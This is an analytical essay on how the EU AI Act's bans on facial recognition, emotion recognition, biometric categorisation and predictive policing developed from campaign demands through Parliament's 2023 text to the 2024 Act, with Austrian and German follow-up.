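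The November 2021 statement does not say whether its ban covers places. EDRi's August submission included forecasts based on location, and the September 2023 statement, which epicenter.works signed, explicitly demanded a ban on systems aimed at individuals, groups, and places or areas.

The central argument against forecasts about individuals is the presumption of innocence. The March 2022 statement objects that authorities treat people as criminals before they have done what the software predicts. Taken literally, this objection would also apply to much ordinary police work, since officers question suspects before any conviction and judges consider the risk of reoffending. But ordinary suspicion should come from something the suspect did, while a score can rise because other people with similar records or from the same neighbourhood committed crimes. Nobody can disprove such a score by pointing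 to their own conduct.

The argument from the presumption of innocence is weaker when police forecast crime by place, because the forecast doesn't name a suspect. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) argues that some forecasts challenge the presumption "on a collective basis". That stretches a right that protects individual defendants, although officers may well stop residents of a flagged area more often.

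Biased records are a more serious problem for forecasts about places. Police records contain the offences police learned about, which for some crimes depends on where officers were looking. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. The police have ten patrols, and each records five offences a month wherever it goes. The table shows district A's share of all recorded offences under two ways of using the forecast.

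| How the police divide the patrols | Start | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded offences | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Eight to the district with more records, two to the other | 60% | 67% | 72% | 77% |

The original bias never disappears in the first case, however much data the police collect, and it grows in the second, where each month's figures seem to confirm the forecast. The numbers are invented, and real software is more complicated. The same records can also raise the risk scores of people who live in district A.

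The signatories did not believe technical checks could fix this. EDRi argues that historical police data can stand in for race and for social and economic status, so deleting ethnicity from the data is not enough. Trade secrets and opaque models also make it hard for a defendant to challenge a score. The March 2022 statement concludes that discrimination is so ingrained in the records that *all* such systems will reinforce it. The word "all" is too strong, because the distortion in the example above comes from the police finding the offences themselves. Victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, so burglary records depend much less on where the police have been.

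That is also the best case for letting the police use forecasts to allocate patrols. Commanders have to send their officers somewhere, and without software they will rely on the same records or on their own impressions, which may be just as biased. A narrower rule could allow forecasts of burglaries by area and forbid risk scores for individuals. The campaigners reply that software makes old patterns of policing seem more objective than they are, and that extra patrols lead to more stops of people who have nothing to do with burglary. Trust matters too, because people who distrust the police probably report fewer crimes.

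These are good reasons to audit such forecasts and to limit what officers may do in the marked areas, but they do not show that every map is worse than a commander's guess. Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025) reports that in June 2025, after the Act's partial ban had taken effect, authorities across Europe were still forecasting where crime might occur and profiling people as criminals.

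## How much did Parliament adopt in June 2023, and what became of it?

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban anyone from using live remote identification in public places, without exceptions, as the campaign had centrally demanded. It gave the campaigners less on recorded footage. EU governments then negotiated the exceptions for live identification back in, so on this point the 2024 Act is closer to the Commission's proposal than to Parliament's text. The dispute has since moved to national politics, because the Act lets each country decide whether its police may use live identification at all.

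### The votes

In 2021 Parliament at first supported only a moratorium on facial recognition in public places, according to Fanta, Köver and Dinges in *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a podcast from the German news site netzpolitik.org. That October it went further and adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in policing, which called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by law enforcement and opposed software that predicts people's behaviour from their past or their location. Sarah Chander of EDRi called the resolution a litmus test for the coming law, and it proved to be a fairly good indicator.

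The internal market and civil liberties committees led the work on the Act. Their negotiators agreed on a text that all seven political groups supported, and the committees approved it on 11 May 2023. Before the plenary vote in June, the centre-right European People's Party tried to remove or weaken the bans on public facial recognition, although its own negotiators had accepted them. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) says the party cited vague claims about public safety. The attempt failed, and Parliament adopted the committees' text unchanged.

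Parliament adopted the whole package by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That result makes support for the bans look stronger than it was. Members voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, with majorities that EDRi puts at between 38 and 94 votes. If twenty members had switched sides, the closest of those votes would have gone the other way.

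EDRi called the vote the Reclaim Your Face campaign's biggest achievement so far. I found no reaction to it from Lohninger or epicenter.works.

### What Parliament wrote

Parliament produced its ban on live identification mostly by deleting text. It removed the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have applied to supermarkets as well as the police. It also removed the three exceptions, the authorisation procedure and the paragraph that let member states opt in. But the ban covered only the use of such systems, while the campaigners had also wanted to stop companies from selling them.

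Parliament kept an exception for recorded footage. Only the police could use biometric identification on recordings of public places, and they needed judicial authorisation. The search also had to be strictly necessary, targeted and connected to a specific serious crime that had already happened. The text defined serious crime by Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists offences such as terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking and counterfeiting means of payment, but not murder. It is hard to see why the police should be able to identify a counterfeiter this way but not a murderer, and Parliament may simply have borrowed a convenient existing list.

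Parliament did not adopt the demand for a ban without exceptions. EDRi was disappointed, because it had argued that retrospective identification can be just as harmful as live identification. In Austria, the police could search for a suspect in any intentional offence, most often theft. Parliament's text would still probably have made most of those searches illegal.

On the other three practices Parliament also went part of the way:

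| Practice | The campaign's demand | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification | Ban in public places for everyone, on sale as well as use, without exceptions | Ban on use in public places for everyone, without exceptions | Ban on police use in public places, with three exceptions that each country can adopt or reject |
| Retrospective identification | The same ban as for live footage | Ban on searching recordings of public places, except by police after a listed serious crime and with judicial approval | No ban; high-risk, with extra limits on police searches |
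| Emotion recognition | General ban; part of the coalition later accepted an exemption for assistive technology | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on all sorting of people in public places, and on sorting by protected traits anywhere | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits, except in approved therapy with consent | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for police |
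| Predictive policing | Ban on police and criminal justice predictions, profiles and risk assessments | Ban on forecasts based on profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour | Ban on predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality traits |

EDRi found it incoherent to ban emotion recognition in four settings and allow it elsewhere, since the software is just as unscientific in a shop as in a police station. EDRi is right about the software, but the campaign also objected that people should not have to control their facial expressions for someone with power over them. Police officers, border guards, employers and teachers all have that kind of power, so Parliament's four settings are easier to defend than EDRi suggests.

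Parliament's official summary describes a ban on predictive policing systems based on "profiling, location or past criminal behaviour". The adopted wording is narrower and less clear. It mentions "the person's location", which differs from a forecast for a district, but its reference to the past crimes of groups might have covered some such forecasts. A court would have had to decide whether the police could still use a map of likely burglaries.

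Parliament also extended the ban on social scoring to companies, a change requested in the November 2021 statement. It widened the protection of vulnerable people to include those vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The ban on manipulative systems still required harm, but "significant harm" replaced the Commission's "physical or psychological harm".

### Behaviour and borders

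Some members wanted to go further and ban automated behavioural surveillance, which uses software to flag conduct in camera images as suspicious without necessarily identifying anyone. France was preparing to use similar software at the 2024 Olympics. Their amendment failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023), a press release from a Pirate Party member who supported it. EDRi gives the margin as 27 rather than 29. By either count, fifteen members could have reversed the outcome by switching sides. epicenter.works signed a call for such a ban three months later.

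Migration was the other large gap. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) welcomed the bans but criticised them in its headline for not protecting migrants at the borders, and Amnesty International made the same criticism that day. Parliament had banned emotion recognition in border management, but it did not adopt the wider ban on profiling where it restricts the right to seek asylum, and it rejected an attempt to outlaw using AI to push people back at the border. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the lead negotiators, argued that the new bans did protect people on the move. EDRi doubted this and also pointed out that the Act regulates AI, so it leaves the underlying databases of migrants' fingerprints and faces largely alone.

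### Why the exceptions came back

Parliament could not pass the Act without the agreement of the Council, where the member states' governments vote, and the Council's position had widened the Commission's exceptions. EDRi reported in June 2023 that several governments had already said they would not accept bans on biometric identification, though Austria and Germany openly disagreed with the Council's position.

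The governments essentially argued for narrow exceptions in emergencies. They are also responsible for the police and take the blame after an attack, which probably made them reluctant to give up a tool before they knew how useful it was. But they asked for more than emergency powers. After the deal, netzpolitik.org published a document from the negotiations that Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* describes as a wish list. It included emotion recognition, retrospective analysis of video and automatic classification of people by ethnicity, which emergencies such as a missing child do not explain.

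The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks, as EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) reported. Parliament also wanted other things from the law, including new rules for general-purpose AI, and could have lost the whole Act by insisting on every ban. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the negotiations for her group in Parliament, opposed the deal over biometric recognition. Parliament nevertheless approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the European Parliament (2024) noted that this position replaced its amendments of June 2023.

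The final Act bans live identification by the police in public places and then allows it for three purposes:

- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

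The third exception is tighter than the Commission's version, which had 32 categories and a threshold of three years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when the police have 24 hours to request approval. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

Retrospective identification was removed from the list of bans and is now classed as high-risk. Police searching for a particular suspect must ask a judicial or administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect if the search rests on objective facts linked to the offence. This is a large gap for Austria, because the police there use their software precisely to identify unknown faces.

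Reclaim Your Face complained bitterly in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the law would not ban most of the practices the campaign opposed and would instead set conditions for using them, for the first time in the EU. The complaint is fair for recorded footage, but it understates the limits on live identification, which police may not use at all in a country that passes no law on the subject. EDRi recognised this in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) and told campaigners to concentrate on national parliaments, which may adopt stricter rules than the Act or ban live identification completely.

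The same guide claims that the Act already prohibits remote identification by anyone other than the police. That is hard to reconcile with its explanation that all retrospective identification is high-risk, whoever uses it, because high-risk systems are legal under the Act. For a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, the General Data Protection Regulation is a greater legal risk than the Act.

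### Austria objects

When the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, Austria recorded its objections in the *AT Protokollerklärung*. It said that the exceptions for live identification go too far and do not match the Austrian understanding of a proportionate interference with fundamental rights. Austria acknowledged the safeguards that negotiators had added but considered them insufficient. It also said that retrospective identification by the police is just as serious an intrusion and should have been banned, along with emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

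This is very close to the campaign's position, but Austria wanted these practices listed as banned "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. It also questioned whether a law regulating the market for products should deal with police methods. Austrian police were using retrospective identification while the government was telling the Council that it should be banned.

epicenter.works made good use of the statement. On 10 December 2024 epicenter.works quoted it in the paper that asks Austria to create no legal basis for live identification. Because the Act's exceptions take effect only through national law, and Austria had no such law, the organisation could get what it wanted if parliament did nothing. The demand was much smaller than the one of 2021. It concerned live identification by the Austrian police and left out recorded footage, apart from one case of a mistaken match that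 the paper used as a warning.

### The climate protester

The next success concerned recorded images. In March 2023 activists protested against a gas industry conference in Vienna, and the police arrested about 140 people. One of them, whom the press calls N., refused to identify himself, so officers photographed him and later ran the photograph through the facial recognition software. Prosecutors eventually dropped the cases against 165 activists, including N. He learned about the search only when he asked the police what data they held on him, and epicenter.works then filed a complaint on his behalf with the Austrian data protection authority.

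In July 2026 the press reported that the authority had ruled the search unlawful. The ruling rested on the lack of a legal basis, not on the AI Act, which was not yet law when the police photographed N. According to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, the authority rejected the ministry's view that section 75 of the Security Police Act, which does not mention facial recognition, was a sufficient legal basis.

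epicenter.works relied on Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. Its references to Article 8 are correct: the article requires a basis in law for police data processing, and the national law has to specify the objectives, the data and the purposes. Its reference to Article 11 as the rule on special categories of data is not. That rule is Article 10, which allows the police to use biometric data for identification only where it is strictly necessary and subject to appropriate safeguards. Article 11 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and it is where the right to human intervention comes from. The slip may exist only in the article and not in the complaint, but the difference matters. The ministry could answer an argument from Article 11 by pointing to the investigator who chooses among the 30 candidates. Article 10 applies however many people look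 at the result.

epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied on the same law was illegal. The authority decided only N.'s complaint, but its reasoning does seem to apply to the others. Kurier's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* (2026) reads the decision the same way.

The ruling leaves open the possibility of police using such software lawfully. The authority suggested that a proper law might include limits to certain offences or urgent cases, prior approval by a court or independent body, and checks for discrimination. Lohninger does not appear in the coverage, but Sebastian Kneidinger, a policy adviser who spoke for epicenter.works, asked for the searches to stop for now and for a clear law on when they are permissible. The 2021 joint statement that epicenter.works helped draft did not allow for such a law. Perhaps the organisation still prefers a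 ban and was asking for what it could get.

Both epicenter.works and Kurier illustrate the need for safeguards with the Austrian whom Serbia held for two months. In autumn 2023 the Serbian authorities detained him on an international arrest warrant from prosecutors in Graz, who believed he led a gang of counterfeiters. Their suspicion rested on a supermarket's surveillance video, in which, epicenter.works says, facial recognition software had wrongly identified him. He went free when it emerged that he was the wrong man. (The December 2024 paper dates what is apparently the same error to 2019, which may refer to an earlier stage of the case.)

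The case is awkward for anyone who trusts narrow exceptions. Counterfeiting is on the list of serious crimes that Parliament used in June 2023, so even Parliament's text could have allowed this search if a judge approved it. Austrian law also normally requires a court to approve an arrest order, and that requirement evidently did not stop the mistake. But the warrant was issued because investigators and prosecutors treated a resemblance as an identification, which the interior ministry has always said nobody should do. A rule against arresting anyone based on a match alone would have helped this man as much as a ban.

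The ministry had four weeks to challenge the decision on N. before the Federal Administrative Court. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an appeal, or of a bill to give the software a legal basis. On 3 November the ministry had announced that police throughout the country would use another biometric tool, mobile fingerprint scanners, according to APA-OTS's *Fingerabdruckscans bundesweit im Einsatz* (2026). These scanners identify a person standing in front of an officer, so they fall outside the dispute about remote identification.

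### Germany and Italy

In 2024 EDRi thought a national ban had good prospects in Germany and Austria, but this proved too hopeful for Germany. In July 2025 police in the state of Hesse began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station. A year later the Bundestag voted to allow the federal police to compare biometric data in real time, as taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported.

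Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes a wave of new federal and state police laws that would let the police use AI to monitor public places and turn the internet into a police database. Other bills would let the police and the migration office search the internet by face, and experts at a Bundestag hearing in September 2026 judged them unconstitutional, according to Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*. The AI Act may also prevent such searches, since it bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet, and it is unclear how the police could search the whole web for a face without one.

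In *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung*, an interview on the Swiss news site watson, Silini (2026) notes that Italy had also recently permitted facial recognition, although the country's data protection authority had earlier regarded live scanning as mass surveillance.
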